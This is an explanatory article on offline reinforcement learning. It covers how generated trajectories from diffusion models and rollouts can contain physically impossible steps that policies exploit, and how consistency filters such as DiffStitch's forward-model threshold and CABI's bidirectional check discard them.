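# Filtering generated trajectories by dynamics-model consistency in offline reinforcement learning

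## What are offline reinforcement learning and generated trajectories?

Offline reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from a fixed set of recorded experience, without trying anything out. The records might be treatment histories from a hospital or the logs of a robot arm. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) motivate the approach by pointing out that ordinary reinforcement learning works by trial and error, which is expensive in robotics and dangerous in medicine or driving. Records are often plentiful but unbalanced, so researchers add trajectories, or sequences of steps, generated by a learned model. Some of these trajectories could never happen in reality. One way to remove them is a consistency filter, which checks every generated step against a second learned model and discards the trajectories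 that fail.

### A robot in a corridor

A small robot moves along a corridor of six cells, numbered 0 to 5, with a charging dock in cell 5. At each step it can move one cell left or right, and the run ends when it reaches the dock. Its *state* is the cell it occupies, and its *action* is the move it makes. The *reward* is a number the task's designer assigns to each step, here 1 for reaching the dock and 0 otherwise. A *transition* is one step, made up of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. A *trajectory* is a sequence of successive transitions. The *dynamics* determine the next state from the current state and action. In the corridor, each move changes the cell number by one, while a walking robot's dynamics involve joints, friction and contact with the ground.

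The *return* is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, usually with later rewards counting for less. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a *discount factor* between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a robot that starts in cell 2 and heads straight for the dock arrives on its third move, and its return is 0.9² = 0.81. If it first steps left, it needs five moves, and its return is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. A *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state, and reinforcement learning aims to find a policy with the highest possible expected return.

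Many algorithms get there by estimating Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. For the robot that heads for the dock, Q(2, right) is 0.81 and Q(2, left) is 0.66. Given correct numbers, acting well just means picking the largest. To learn them, the algorithm repeatedly moves each estimate towards a target:

Q(s, a) → r + γ × (the largest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′)

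where r is the reward and s′ the next state. Each estimate therefore leans on the estimates for the step after it.

### Why a fixed dataset makes this hard

In offline reinforcement learning, the learner has only the transitions recorded by an earlier policy, or mix of policies, called the *behaviour policy*. If that policy never went near the dock, no algorithm will discover it. Levine and colleagues set this limitation aside because nothing can be done about it, and concentrate on a less obvious one that appears even when the data is decent.

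Suppose that every recorded robot in cell 4 moved right. The data then has no examples of moving left from cell 4, but a neural network still outputs a value for that action. Suppose it outputs 1.5, although no return in this corridor exceeds 1. The target takes the largest value, so Q(3, right) becomes 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35 when it should be 0.9, and Q(2, right) becomes about 1.22 when it should be 0.81. The resulting policy moves right from cell 3 and left from cell 4, so the robot goes back and forth between them and never docks. If the robot could practise, it would try moving left, receive no reward, and lower its estimate. Offline training can't make this correction, so the error remains and spreads to the values of other cells.

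Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call this kind of mistake extrapolation error. The estimates can be too high or too low, but picking the maximum favours those that are too high. Levine and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which soft actor-critic, a standard online algorithm, was trained offline on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The return improved at first, then fell sharply as training continued. Adding more data did not generally prevent the collapse, so this was not ordinary overfitting.

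This problem is an instance of *distribution shift*, in which a network is trained on one distribution of states and actions and then used on another. States and actions that the dataset covers thinly or not at all are *out-of-distribution*. Distribution shift also hurts a policy that only imitates the recorded actions. Levine and colleagues cite a result about an imitator that has the optimal action for every recorded state but still errs at a rate ε. Over a run of H steps, the bound on its mistakes grows with H²ε, because a single mistake can lead it into states for which it has no examples. If it could collect optimal actions for the states it reaches, the bound would grow with Hε. For a 1% error rate and 100 steps, H²ε is 100 and Hε is 1.

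### Forward and inverse dynamics models

A *forward dynamics model* takes a state and an action and predicts the next state: from cell 2 and "right", it should output cell 3. An *inverse dynamics model* takes two successive states and infers the action between them: from cells 2 and 3, it should output "right". Both learn from the same recorded transitions by regression, which means adjusting a network until its predictions sit as close as possible to the recorded answers. With squared distance as the measure, the two training objectives are:

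- Forward model f: minimise the average of ‖f(s, a) − s′‖².
- Inverse model g: minimise the average of ‖g(s, s′) − a‖².

A reward model trained in the same way predicts r from s and a. According to *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025), a forward model usually predicts the change in state, s′ − s. This helps keep successive predictions close together.

Regression makes a model accurate near its training data but gives little guarantee of accuracy elsewhere. In *MOPO*, Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) expect a forward model to grow less accurate the further it gets from recorded behaviour, and offline training collects no new data to correct it. An inverse model outputs an action for any pair of states, including pairs that no single action connects. Given cells 1 and 4, for example, it will output a move, most likely "right", although no single move covers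 that distance.

### Rolling out a model step by step

The older way to make synthetic data is the *rollout*. Starting from a recorded state, the policy picks an action, the forward model predicts the next state, and the reward model predicts the reward. The process then repeats from the predicted state. Yu and colleagues build on a rollout method called model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), which runs rollouts of k steps from states in the dataset, stores them separately, and trains the policy on recorded and generated transitions together.

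Each prediction in a rollout after the first starts from the previous one, so small errors compound as the rollout gets longer. The policy's actions also affect which states the rollout reaches, and training for reward can steer the policy towards states where the model's errors inflate the predicted reward (*model exploitation*).

### Sampling whole trajectories from a diffusion model

The other approach produces an entire sequence at once. It needs a *generator*, a model trained on recorded trajectories to produce new ones like them. The generator is often a diffusion model, the type of model behind many image generators. *Deep Generative Models for Offline Policy Learning* (Chen, Ganguly and colleagues, 2024) surveys the use of diffusion models in offline reinforcement learning as policies, planners and sources of synthetic data.

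A diffusion model learns to remove noise from data. During training, the algorithm adds a known amount of random noise to a recorded trajectory and trains a network to predict that noise, again by squared error. To generate a trajectory, it starts from pure noise and runs the network many times, removing a little of the predicted noise on each pass, until the result resembles a recorded trajectory. *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues, 2022) presents Diffuser, a system that represents a trajectory as a grid with one column per time step, each holding a state and an action. Each pass denoises all the columns at once. A single pass relates only nearby columns to one another, but over many passes this local consistency spreads along the whole sequence.

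This avoids the compounding errors of a rollout, but no part of the procedure computes the next state from the current state and action. The network has only learned from examples which states and actions tend to appear next to each other, so a sample can look plausible while containing a step that the real dynamics would never produce.

Without guidance, a generator also reproduces the quality of its data. If the recorded robots mostly moved slowly, the generated ones will too. *Return guidance* can correct this by steering generation towards higher returns. Janner and colleagues train a separate network to predict a trajectory's return, and at each denoising step they nudge the sample in the direction that raises the prediction. The centre μ of the next sample moves to μ + αΣ∇J(μ), where J is the return predictor, ∇J(μ) is the direction in which it rises fastest, Σ is the spread of the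 noise at that step, and α is the strength of the nudge. Diffuser uses the result as a plan, carrying out the first action and then generating again, but the same nudge can also produce high-return training data.

### Stitching trajectories together

Another remedy is to recombine parts of the recorded trajectories. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two recorded journeys, one from A to B and one from B to C. A learner that joins them can travel from A to C, although no record shows the full trip. Algorithms that estimate Q can often do this unaided when the trajectories cross, because value estimates propagate backwards through the shared state. When the trajectories come close without crossing, the network may still connect them by generalising.

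Wide gaps between recorded trajectories are harder to bridge. In the corridor, suppose one robot moved back and forth between cells 0 and 1 and earned nothing, while another started in cell 3 and walked to the dock. No recorded trajectory goes from cell 1 to cell 3, so the first robot's data has no link to the reward. Generative *trajectory stitching* creates the missing segment through cell 2. If the first record runs 0, 1, 0, 1, the joined trajectory reaches the dock on its seventh move, and its return is 0.9⁶, about 0.53, compared with 0 for the first record.

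*DiffStitch* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2024) automates this. It picks a low-reward and a high-reward trajectory at random, then works out how many steps should lie between them, since too few or too many would force impossible movements. A diffusion model continues the low-reward trajectory from its last state, and the number of steps is the position of the generated state most similar to the start of the high-reward trajectory. The diffusion model then fills in the missing states with both ends held fixed, much as an image model fills a hole in a photograph.

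At this point the segment contains only states. An inverse dynamics model predicts the action between each pair of neighbouring states, and a reward model predicts the rewards. Li and colleagues generate the states separately because actions and rewards usually change less smoothly over time. Since the states and actions come from different networks, they may not match, so DiffStitch tests each segment with a forward model before adding it to the data.

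Synthetic Experience Replay (SER), a diffusion method that Li and colleagues use as a comparison, generates isolated transitions rather than sequences, so a learner that needs trajectories cannot use its output.

### The learners

A dataset, enlarged or not, still needs an algorithm to turn it into a policy. Four of them recur in the experiments:

- *Behaviour cloning* copies: it trains a policy by supervised learning to reproduce the recorded actions, so its quality depends heavily on whoever produced them.
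- *TD3+BC*, from Fujimoto and Gu, takes an online algorithm called TD3 and adds a cloning term, so that the policy maximises λQ(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)², where π(s) is the policy's action, a the recorded one, and λ sets the balance between value and imitation.
- *Implicit Q-learning (IQL)*, which Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021) introduce in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, never evaluates an action outside the dataset: it estimates how good the better recorded actions are, using a lopsided squared error that punishes underestimates more than overestimates, and then clones the recorded actions with extra weight on the good ones.
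- *Decision Transformer*, from Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, treats the problem as sequence prediction and outputs the next action from the past states and actions together with the return that the user asks for.

TD3+BC and IQL can train on individual transitions. Decision Transformer needs sequences of consecutive transitions, so Li and colleagues could not usefully train it on data from SER. All four methods stay close to their training data, which protects them when the data is real. But they treat generated transitions the same as recorded ones, so even IQL, which avoids evaluating actions outside the dataset, can learn from a false transition inside it.

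### The D4RL benchmark and its scores

Most of the experiments use D4RL, a public collection of offline datasets from Fu and colleagues. Each dataset comes with a simulator, so researchers can train a policy offline and then run it to measure its reward. The locomotion tasks use the simulated robots HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. The Adroit pen task, in which a robot hand twirls a pen, is harder, with 24 action dimensions and, in one version, very little data.

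| Dataset | Origin | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | A policy whose training stopped early | 1 million steps |
| Medium-replay | Everything recorded while training up to the medium level | About 100,000 to 200,000 steps |
| Medium-expert | Equal parts expert and weaker data | 2 million steps |
| Pen-human | Human demonstrations | 25 trajectories |
| Pen-cloned | Half demonstrations, half runs of a policy that imitates them | 500,000 steps |

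Raw returns differ wildly between tasks, so D4RL reports a *normalised score*:

score = 100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return)

A policy that acts at random scores 0 and an expert scores 100. The formula uses undiscounted returns. For HalfCheetah, *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists reference returns of −280.18 for the random policy and 12,135.0 for the expert. A policy with a return of 6,000 therefore scores 100 × 6,280.18 / 12,415.18, or about 50.6, and one point equals roughly 124 units of raw return. Scores can fall below 0, and they can also exceed 100 because the expert is only a strong reference policy.

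Fujimoto and Gu found that the performance of policies trained offline, including their own, can vary widely from one test episode to the next, which an average score conceals. In many papers, researchers also tune an algorithm by running candidate policies in the simulator, even though offline learning is supposed to avoid that interaction. Jackson and colleagues argue that published scores are often not directly comparable because they partly reflect how much tuning each team could do.

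## Why do policies exploit errors in a learned model?

Training a policy to maximize reward under a learned model favors the actions that the model scores highest. An action can score highly because it is good or because the model overestimates it, and the training algorithm can't distinguish these cases from the score alone. The more actions it compares, the more the model is likely to have overestimated the highest-scoring one.

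### Picking the highest of many estimates

Suppose a robot has ten possible actions, all worth 0, and a model estimates the value of each with a random error. The errors follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the model has no overall bias. If the robot chooses the action with the highest estimate, that estimate will be about 1.5 on average, even though the action is worth 0. With a hundred actions it will be about 2.5, and with a thousand about 3.2.

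The effect is weaker when actions really do differ in value. If the true values and the model's errors both have a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking of a hundred actions has a predicted value of about 3.5 and a true value of about 1.8. Searching a flawed model can therefore improve a policy even when the predicted return is twice the real one.

Offline data makes the problem worse because the errors are larger for some actions than for others. Suppose again that there are a hundred worthless actions. The dataset covers ninety of them well, and their errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. The other ten are out-of-distribution, and their errors have a standard deviation of 1. About 99% of the time, the highest estimate belongs to one of those ten. The algorithm favours unfamiliar actions only because it picks the highest estimate and the largest errors occur where data is sparse.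 Running the model again doesn't average out the errors, since a fixed model makes the same error whenever it receives the same state and action.

*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) illustrates the problem with a maze. One predicted route reaches the goal in 3 steps instead of 7 by passing through a wall. With a reward of 1 at the goal and γ = 0.9, the impossible route has a return of 0.81 and the valid one 0.53, so any method that ranks routes by return will choose the impossible one. In the paper's experiments, models of 10 × 10 mazes, each trained on 500 recorded transitions, predicted 87.6% of transitions correctly on average, which leaves about one in eight wrong. A single false opening in a wall can change which route has the highest predicted return.

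### How one-step errors grow

A forward model that is accurate over one step can be far off after fifty. Let eₖ be the distance between the predicted and the real state after k steps of the same actions. At every step the model adds a new error of at most η, and it also carries the old error forward, possibly enlarged:

eₖ₊₁ ≤ L × eₖ + η

Suppose the model's one-step error from a correct state is at most η, and L is the largest factor by which the model can multiply the distance between two states in one step. Starting from a correct state, the error after k steps is at most η(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹). With L = 1, the bound is 10η after ten steps. With L = 1.1, it is about 16η after ten steps and 1,164η after fifty. With L = 0.9, it never exceeds 10η. The dynamics of a walking robot close to losing its balance can increase the distance between states, since a small difference in where a foot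 lands can decide whether the robot falls.

The one-step error η doesn't stay constant either. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains robot policies inside a *world model*, a learned model of the environment that in this case predicts video. According to the paper, the model's errors compound because it conditions on frames it has generated itself, and because the policy's actions drift away from those in the model's training data as the policy changes.

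They also measured the growth on held-out trajectories using LPIPS, which scores the visual difference between predicted and real frames. For their own model, the score rose from 0.047 over 128 frames to 0.091 over 512. For Cosmos-Predict2, a video model from NVIDIA, it rose from 0.164 to 0.315. Both scores roughly doubled while the rollout became four times as long, so the error grew much more slowly than in the exponential case. But a visual score can miss the errors that matter most, because a gripper that closes just beside a handle looks almost the same as one that closes on it.

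Starting rollouts closer to the decisive moment leaves fewer steps for errors to build up. Jiang and colleagues started some rollouts from recorded frames shortly before the point where the policy tended to fail. When they removed this feature, average success on two groups of simulated tasks fell from 82.5% to 79.7%.

### From prediction error to return

For a policy trained on reward, an error in the predicted state matters only through its effect on return. The *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh published in 2002, limits that effect. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) uses a tighter version that Lobel and Parr proved in 2024. It compares the same policy under the real dynamics and under the model, with identical rewards between 0 and 1, and it has three ingredients:

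- J(π) is the expected return of policy π in reality, and Ĵ(π) is its expected return under the model.
- h = 1/(1 − γ) is the *effective horizon*. It equals the sum of all the discount weights, which makes it the highest possible return. For γ = 0.9 it is 10.
- d is the model error, the largest *total variation distance* between the real and predicted next states over all states and actions. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. If a move always leads to cell 3, and the model gives cell 3 a probability of 0.99 and cell 2 a probability of 0.01, the distance is 0.01.

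The lemma is then:

|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ h − h / (1 + (h − 1)d)

The bound comes from comparing a real run with a predicted run, matched as closely as their probabilities allow. At each step they separate with probability at most d, and until then they earn the same rewards. The fraction on the right is the worst-case discounted number of steps before they separate. After that, the bound assumes that one run earns the maximum reward at every step and the other earns nothing.

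For a model error d of 0.01, the bound is about 0.83 at a horizon h of 10 and about 50, or half the highest possible return, at a horizon of 100. When d is very small, the bound is close to h(h − 1)d, so it grows with the square of the horizon. The bound on an imitator's mistakes grows in the same way for a similar reason, since one early error can spoil every step after it.

### When model and reality rank policies differently

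*All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026) says researchers typically formalize exploitation with a number C, the most by which a policy's real return can fall short of its predicted return. C doesn't distinguish harmful overestimates from those that raise every policy's score equally, which do no harm.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses a definition based on order instead. A model is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

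J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π).

In the corridor, suppose no recorded robot moved left from cell 0, where it would hit the end wall and stay put. The model wrongly predicts that this move leads to the dock. For a robot in cell 1, always moving right earns 0.9³, or about 0.73, both in reality and under the model. Always moving left earns 0.9 under the model but 0 in reality, so anyone who trusted the model would pick the worse policy.

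The paper's main theorem implies that such pairs are very hard to avoid. A policy can be described by the probability of each action in each state. A set of policies contains an *open subset* if it includes some policy and every policy obtained by a sufficiently small change to its probabilities. On any such set, every imperfect model is exploitable unless the model or reality gives all the policies the same return, or both rank all the policies identically.

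The proof compares the direction in which a small change to the policy raises the return fastest under the model with the corresponding direction in reality. If the two directions differ, some small adjustment raises the predicted return and lowers the real one, so the policies before and after the adjustment form the pair. If the directions agree at every policy in the open subset, the two rankings must agree on all policies. This follows because the return is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, and a relationship between such functions on a small region extends to the whole space.

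The theorem still holds when the set is restricted to policies within any fixed margin of the best one, or to policies that are almost deterministic. But it proves only that an inversion exists. The inversion may be as small as a thousandth of a point, and it may never occur in training.

The paper also claims that exploitation persists when there are only finitely many policies to choose from, but its support for this claim is weaker. It draws a contrast with *reward hacking*, a parallel failure in which the reward function is wrong instead of the dynamics. Skalse and colleagues showed in 2022 that harmless imperfect rewards exist for almost any finite set of policies. The paper's counterexample to an equally general guarantee for dynamics is a task with three policies that every possible model ranks in the same order. No model of that task is exploitable, so the example gives no reason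 to think that choosing among a handful of fixed policies is dangerous.

According to the paper's history of the term "model exploitation", "model bias" and "compounding error" came into reinforcement learning from control theory, and Jeff Schneider was already writing about exploitation in a related sense in 1996. In 2018 Kurutach and colleagues described policies that exploit regions where a learned model lacks data. The phrase "model exploitation" became fixed after Ha and Schmidhuber's 2018 work on world models and the 2019 paper that introduced MBPO. MOPO and other cautious offline methods appeared a year later. Since the 1990s, roboticists have used the term *sim-to-real gap* for a closely related problem, in which a controller tuned in a hand-built simulator fails on the physical machine.

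### How long a horizon is safe

Since tiny inversions rarely matter, the paper adds a tolerance ε. It counts a pair of policies only if reality favours one by more than ε and the model favours the other by more than ε. No such pair exists as long as the effective horizon is at most

H(ε, d) = ½ × [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/d)]

This follows from the simulation lemma. If the model and the true environment rank two policies in opposite orders, each by a margin of more than ε, then the model's errors on the two policies must add up to more than 2ε, so at least one error must exceed ε. H is the horizon at which the lemma's bound on the error reaches ε.

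When ε = 1, the formula simplifies to H = 1 + 1/√d, where d is the model error. An error of 0.01 gives a horizon of 11 steps, while a horizon of 100 steps requires an error of 1/99², or about 0.0001. Making the model a hundred times more accurate therefore extends the horizon only about ninefold.

Part of this severity comes from holding the tolerance fixed. An inversion of 1 is a tenth of the highest possible return at a horizon of 10, but only a hundredth at a horizon of 100. If the tolerance grows with the horizon, the required accuracy rises much more slowly:

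| Effective horizon | Largest safe error, ε = 1 | Largest safe error, ε = 10% of the highest return |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.0011 |
| 1,000 | 0.000001 | 0.00011 |

The bound is tight, meaning that some pair of dynamics reaches it exactly. The paper's example has one state with a reward of 1 per step and another with no reward and no exit. One action is safe and the other leads to the second state with probability d, but the model swaps the two actions.

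Most models' errors do not follow this worst-case pattern. The paper also compares the bound with actual inversions in a three-state task with γ = 0.9. A model with an error of 0.81 produced inversions of up to 0.66, against a bound of 8.79. A model with an error of 0.64 produced inversions of up to 4.35, against a bound of 8.52. The bound was far too pessimistic in both cases, and the model that was more accurate by this measure was also more exploitable.

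The theory also covers only finite sets of states and actions, whereas a simulated robot's joint angles and speeds vary continuously. Total variation distance is a poor measure of model error in that setting. If the real dynamics lead to one exact state and the model predicts another, the distance is 1 whether the prediction misses by a millimetre or a metre, and H(1, 1) is only 2 steps. The error d is also a worst case over every state and action, including those missing from the recorded data. One badly modelled action in a state the policy never visits can raise d to 1. So the formula explains why long horizons require such accuracy, but engineers can't use it to choose the length of a HalfCheetah rollout.

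### Learners that never act inside the model

A policy can be misled in this way even if it is never run in a model. A learner such as TD3+BC or IQL may receive a finished dataset that includes some trajectories from a diffusion generator. In that case, the selection happened when the data was generated.

Return guidance is the clearest case. A path through a wall is shorter than the path around it, so its predicted return is higher. The return predictor was trained on recorded trajectories, all of them physically possible, so it had no examples from which to learn that impossible ones should score lower. Generating a hundred trajectories and keeping those with the highest predicted return favors impossible trajectories for the same reason.

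Stitching methods select a high-reward trajectory as the destination. DiffStitch fixes both ends of the gap, so the generated segment always reaches that trajectory, even if a robot could not get there in that number of steps.

Value updates then spread the false reward. Suppose the corridor's false step enters the dataset as an ordinary transition (cell 0, left, reward 1, dock). The dataset also holds an accurate record of a robot moving left from cell 1 to cell 0, and updating on that record passes the error to cell 1. As Q(0, left) approaches 1, the target for moving left from cell 1 approaches 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. This exceeds the correct value of 0.73 for moving right, so a robot in cell 1 turns round and walks into the wall.

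Real records of the same step can dilute the error, but it takes many of them. If the dataset has one real record of bumping into the wall for every false one, Q(0, left) settles at about 0.91, well above the 0.66 for moving right. With nine real records for every false one, it settles at about 0.63, and the robot heads for the dock. Where the dataset has little coverage, there may be no real records to dilute the error.

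Model errors are more dangerous for a policy optimised by rollouts than for one trained on a generated dataset, because the rollout policy's search adapts. The policy chooses the actions whose outcomes the model predicts, so once an error raises the predicted return, the policy visits it more often in later rollouts and searches nearby for more reward, until training ends. With a generated dataset, the amount of selection depends on the strength of the guidance or the number of competing samples, and it ends when generation ends. After that, the learner can give false transitions too much weight but can't produce more of them.

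Once a dataset is finished, its makers can also check every step before training begins. A consistency filter depends on this, but it will miss errors that its checking model shares with the generator.

### Measured gaps in offline learning and planning

Most published measurements come from running a learned model forward to train, plan with or test a policy, so they are indirect evidence about generated datasets.

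Clark, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Generalization for Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained HalfCheetah policies offline on ten-step rollouts from a learned model, with no penalty for uncertain predictions. They then ran each policy for 1,000 steps in the same model, and some of the predicted returns were extreme. The Q-values of several policies also blew up during training, despite the short rollouts. The reward model sometimes made absurd predictions within those ten steps, but the instability also appeared when it did not. Short rollouts evidently don't guarantee safety, since value updates can carry an error much further than the rollout that produced it.

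In *Offline Robotic World Model*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) trained walking policies for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, in a model learned from recorded data. They varied the size of a penalty on uncertain predictions. With a weak penalty, the policies earned high rewards in the model but failed badly on the real dynamics, where the robot collided with things or didn't walk at all. Policies with some of the best predicted scores were among the worst in practice, the kind of inversion that the 2026 definition describes.

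Planning raises the same issue, because a planner searches the model again at every step. Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, warns that optimisers find inputs for which a learned model wrongly predicts large returns or complete safety. To guard against this, Younger uses a value network to estimate the return beyond the end of each plan. The network is trained by IQL's method, so its training targets use only recorded actions.

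The gap between predicted and actual returns is not always large. In *Dream-MPC*, Spieler and Behnke (2026) tested a planner that adjusts its actions in the direction that raises the predicted return fastest. They used Acrobot Swingup, a task in which a two-link pendulum has to swing itself upright. Over three training runs with ten test episodes each, the predicted and actual returns differed only slightly. They suggest this is because the planner looked only 15 steps ahead and replanned at every step, which corrected small errors before they could grow.

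The test is limited evidence about offline learning because the model's training data included fresh experience collected with the planner itself, so further training could correct the model's mistakes. The planner also averaged only 147 points out of a possible 1,000, so the test is weak evidence of how accurate a model would be along the trajectories of a highly successful policy. On Dog Run, a much harder task with a simulated dog, Spieler and Behnke found that episodes with larger errors in the estimated values also tended to have lower returns.

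### Robot policies trained in world models

Many of the newest measurements involve *vision-language-action* models, robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Researchers train them first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning inside a video world model. *WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical failure, in which the generated video shows a completed task, a reward model counts it as a success, and training reinforces the actions that led to it, even though the success does not carry over to real execution.

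Jiang and colleagues compared a policy's success in the world model with its success in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark that stood in for the real environment. During training, success in the world model kept rising while success in LIBERO lagged behind. The gap narrowed after they collected new trajectories with the improved policy and retrained the world model on them.

Adding 1,000 trajectories from the original policy to the first 1,500 raised average success from 75.8% to 77.5%, while adding 1,000 from the improved policy raised it to 82.5%. The model needed data from the states the new policy visited, which strictly offline learning cannot collect.

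Training in an imperfect model can still improve a policy. On a Franka robot arm, the imitation policy succeeded in 51.1% of real trials. Training it with WMPO, an earlier method that treats the world model as an ordinary simulator, raised success to 64.5%, and training it instead with the more careful WoVR raised success to 80.0%. On the less precise AgileX Piper arm, the success rates were 15.5% for imitation, 18.9% for WMPO and 28.9% for WoVR. These results fit the selection argument, in which the selected policy's apparent advantage is partly real and partly model error.

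*A Case of Mistaken Identity* (2026) illustrates how much a world model's errors can lower a policy's success rate on real tasks. It trained one policy in an original world model and another in a repaired version, then ran 50 real trials of each policy in each of four scenes, without telling the operator which policy was running. The policy trained in the original model succeeded in 46.0% of trials, compared with 76.5% for the one trained in the repaired model. The difference was largest in a scene that required two steps in a row, where success rose from 14% to 62%, as one would expect if errors accumulate along a task.

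World models look much better when they only score existing policies. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), the predicted and real success rates of six robot policies had a correlation of 0.983, and the model ranked the policies almost perfectly. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 over a varied set of policies. In both cases the policies were fixed in advance, so the errors of the model that scored them had not shaped them.

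Even without optimisation, a learned model's errors tend to be optimistic. *DreamTrue* (2026) compares predicted and actual outcomes for four policies on three two-armed tasks, and finds that standard world models often showed failed grasps as successful. According to a line fitted to their predictions, a policy that succeeds 10% of the time would appear to succeed about 18% of the time, while one that succeeds 90% of the time would appear to succeed about 91% of the time. The overestimate is largest for the policies that fail most often. This does little harm when someone compares a few finished policies, but during training it rewards attempts that should be discouraged.

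## How does the filter decide which trajectories to discard?

A consistency filter scores each generated step by its *deviation*, the distance between the generated next state and the one the forward model predicts for the same state and action. DiffStitch discards a whole trajectory if any step has a large deviation. Other methods average the deviations, rank them, or cut the trajectory at the first step that fails.

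### How DiffStitch builds a bridge

DiffStitch generates a trial continuation of the low-reward trajectory, up to a fixed horizon of 100 states in the locomotion tasks and 55 in the pen task. It sets the length of its bridge, Δ, to the position of the state in this continuation that most resembles the start of the high-reward trajectory.

The filter compares states using cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two states treated as vectors. This measure ignores the vectors' lengths, so the states (1, 2) and (2, 4) count as a perfect match even though they may be far apart.

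The published formulas also seem to be off by one. If the third state of the continuation is the best match, the robot got there in three moves, with two states in between. DiffStitch leaves room for three states in between, so the bridge takes four moves. A running robot can fit in an extra move by taking slightly shorter steps, but in the corridor the extra move would make the bridge impossible, because cell 3 is two moves from cell 1 and no sequence of three moves leads there.

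Li and colleagues trained the diffusion model to fill in the Δ missing states by hiding random stretches of recorded trajectories and having it reconstruct them. The inverse and reward models then supply the actions and rewards, including those for the two transitions between a recorded state and a generated one. A bridge of Δ states therefore adds Δ + 1 new transitions to test.

### The rejection rule

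For each new transition, the forward model f predicts the next state from the current state and the inferred action. DiffStitch discards the trajectory if, at any step,

‖f(sₜ, aₜ) − sₜ₊₁‖² ≥ δ

where sₜ₊₁ is the next state in the bridge and δ is the threshold, which Li and colleagues set separately for each dataset.

Suppose δ = 2 and a short bridge has squared deviations of 0.3, 0.5 and 2.4. DiffStitch discards the trajectory because the third deviation exceeds 2. A rule based on the mean, which is about 1.07, would have kept it. The stricter rule makes sense because a bridge is meant to connect two trajectories. If the third step is impossible, the robot can't reach the high-reward trajectory this way, however accurate the first two steps are.

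The test can catch both impossible state changes and wrong actions. In the corridor, suppose the generated states jump from cell 1 to cell 4. The inverse model outputs "right", the forward model predicts cell 2, and the squared deviation is (4 − 2)² = 4. Now suppose the states move correctly from cell 2 to cell 3, but the inverse model outputs "left". The forward model predicts cell 1, and the squared deviation is again 4. Training on this transition would have taught the learner that moving left leads to the right. The fault can't be identified from the size of the deviation alone, and an error in the forward model can also produce a large deviation.

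The filter can miss smaller faults. With a threshold of 2, it would keep a jump from cell 1 to cell 3, which has a squared deviation of 1. The squared distance also adds up the squared errors in every component of the state. In the pen task, where a state has 45 components, a total of 2 could mean that one component is off by 1.41 or that all of them are off by about 0.21. The filter treats these cases alike, though their physical effects may differ greatly.

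The pseudocode in the paper's appendix differs slightly from the main text. It discards a trajectory when the largest squared deviation is above δ, rather than at or above δ, which matters only when the two are equal. Read literally, it also tests every transition of the joined trajectory, including the recorded ones on either side of the bridge, so the filter could discard a good bridge because the forward model predicts a recorded transition badly.

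A trajectory that passes goes into the augmented dataset as a single sequence made up of the low-reward record, the bridge and the high-reward record. During training, the learner draws from the original and augmented data in a fixed ratio. Rejecting a trajectory loses no real data, because both original records stay in the original dataset.

The rule rejects long bridges more often than short ones. Suppose every transition has a 99% chance of passing, independently of the others. A bridge with 10 transitions then passes about 90% of the time, while one with 99 transitions, the most that a horizon of 100 allows, passes about 37% of the time. Real errors probably cluster, so the actual figures would differ, but any rule that rejects a trajectory for one bad step will favour short bridges. Short bridges connect trajectories that were already close together, which a learner had the best chance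 of connecting without help.

### CABI and the backward check

Before DiffStitch, *Double Check Your State Before Trusting It* (Lyu, Li and Lu, 2022) used confidence-aware bidirectional offline model-based imagination (CABI), which keeps only the generated steps in ordinary rollouts on which two learned models agree.

CABI adds a *backward dynamics model*, which predicts the preceding state from an action and the next state. It needs this second model because the forward model generates the next state in a rollout, so comparing that state with the forward model's own prediction would be pointless.

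In each forward step, a network trained to produce actions like the recorded ones picks an action, the forward model predicts the next state, and the backward model reconstructs the starting state from that prediction. The deviation is the distance between the real starting state and the reconstructed one. Suppose the forward model wrongly predicts that moving right from cell 2 leads to cell 5. An accurate backward model would place the start of that move in cell 4, so the deviation would be two cells. CABI also generates steps in reverse, starting from a recorded next state, and checks those with the forward model.

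Lyu and colleagues decided against a fixed threshold because it would need careful tuning for each dataset. Instead, CABI keeps the 20% of transitions in each batch with the smallest deviation and discards the rest. These proportions stay the same whatever the quality of the batch, even if all the transitions are accurate or all are wrong.

They illustrate the method with RiskWorld, a small two-dimensional task in which an agent moves around a square with a circular danger zone in the middle. Entering the zone ends the episode, so a dataset of 10,000 random steps contained no transitions starting there. Lyu and colleagues trained models on this data and generated 10,000 transitions with each method:

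- The forward model alone placed many states inside the danger zone.
- The backward model alone placed many there too, and others outside the square altogether.
- With the double check, the plotted samples avoided both regions.

The result shows that two models can disagree where data is missing, but not that they always will. RiskWorld is also far simpler than a robot hand.

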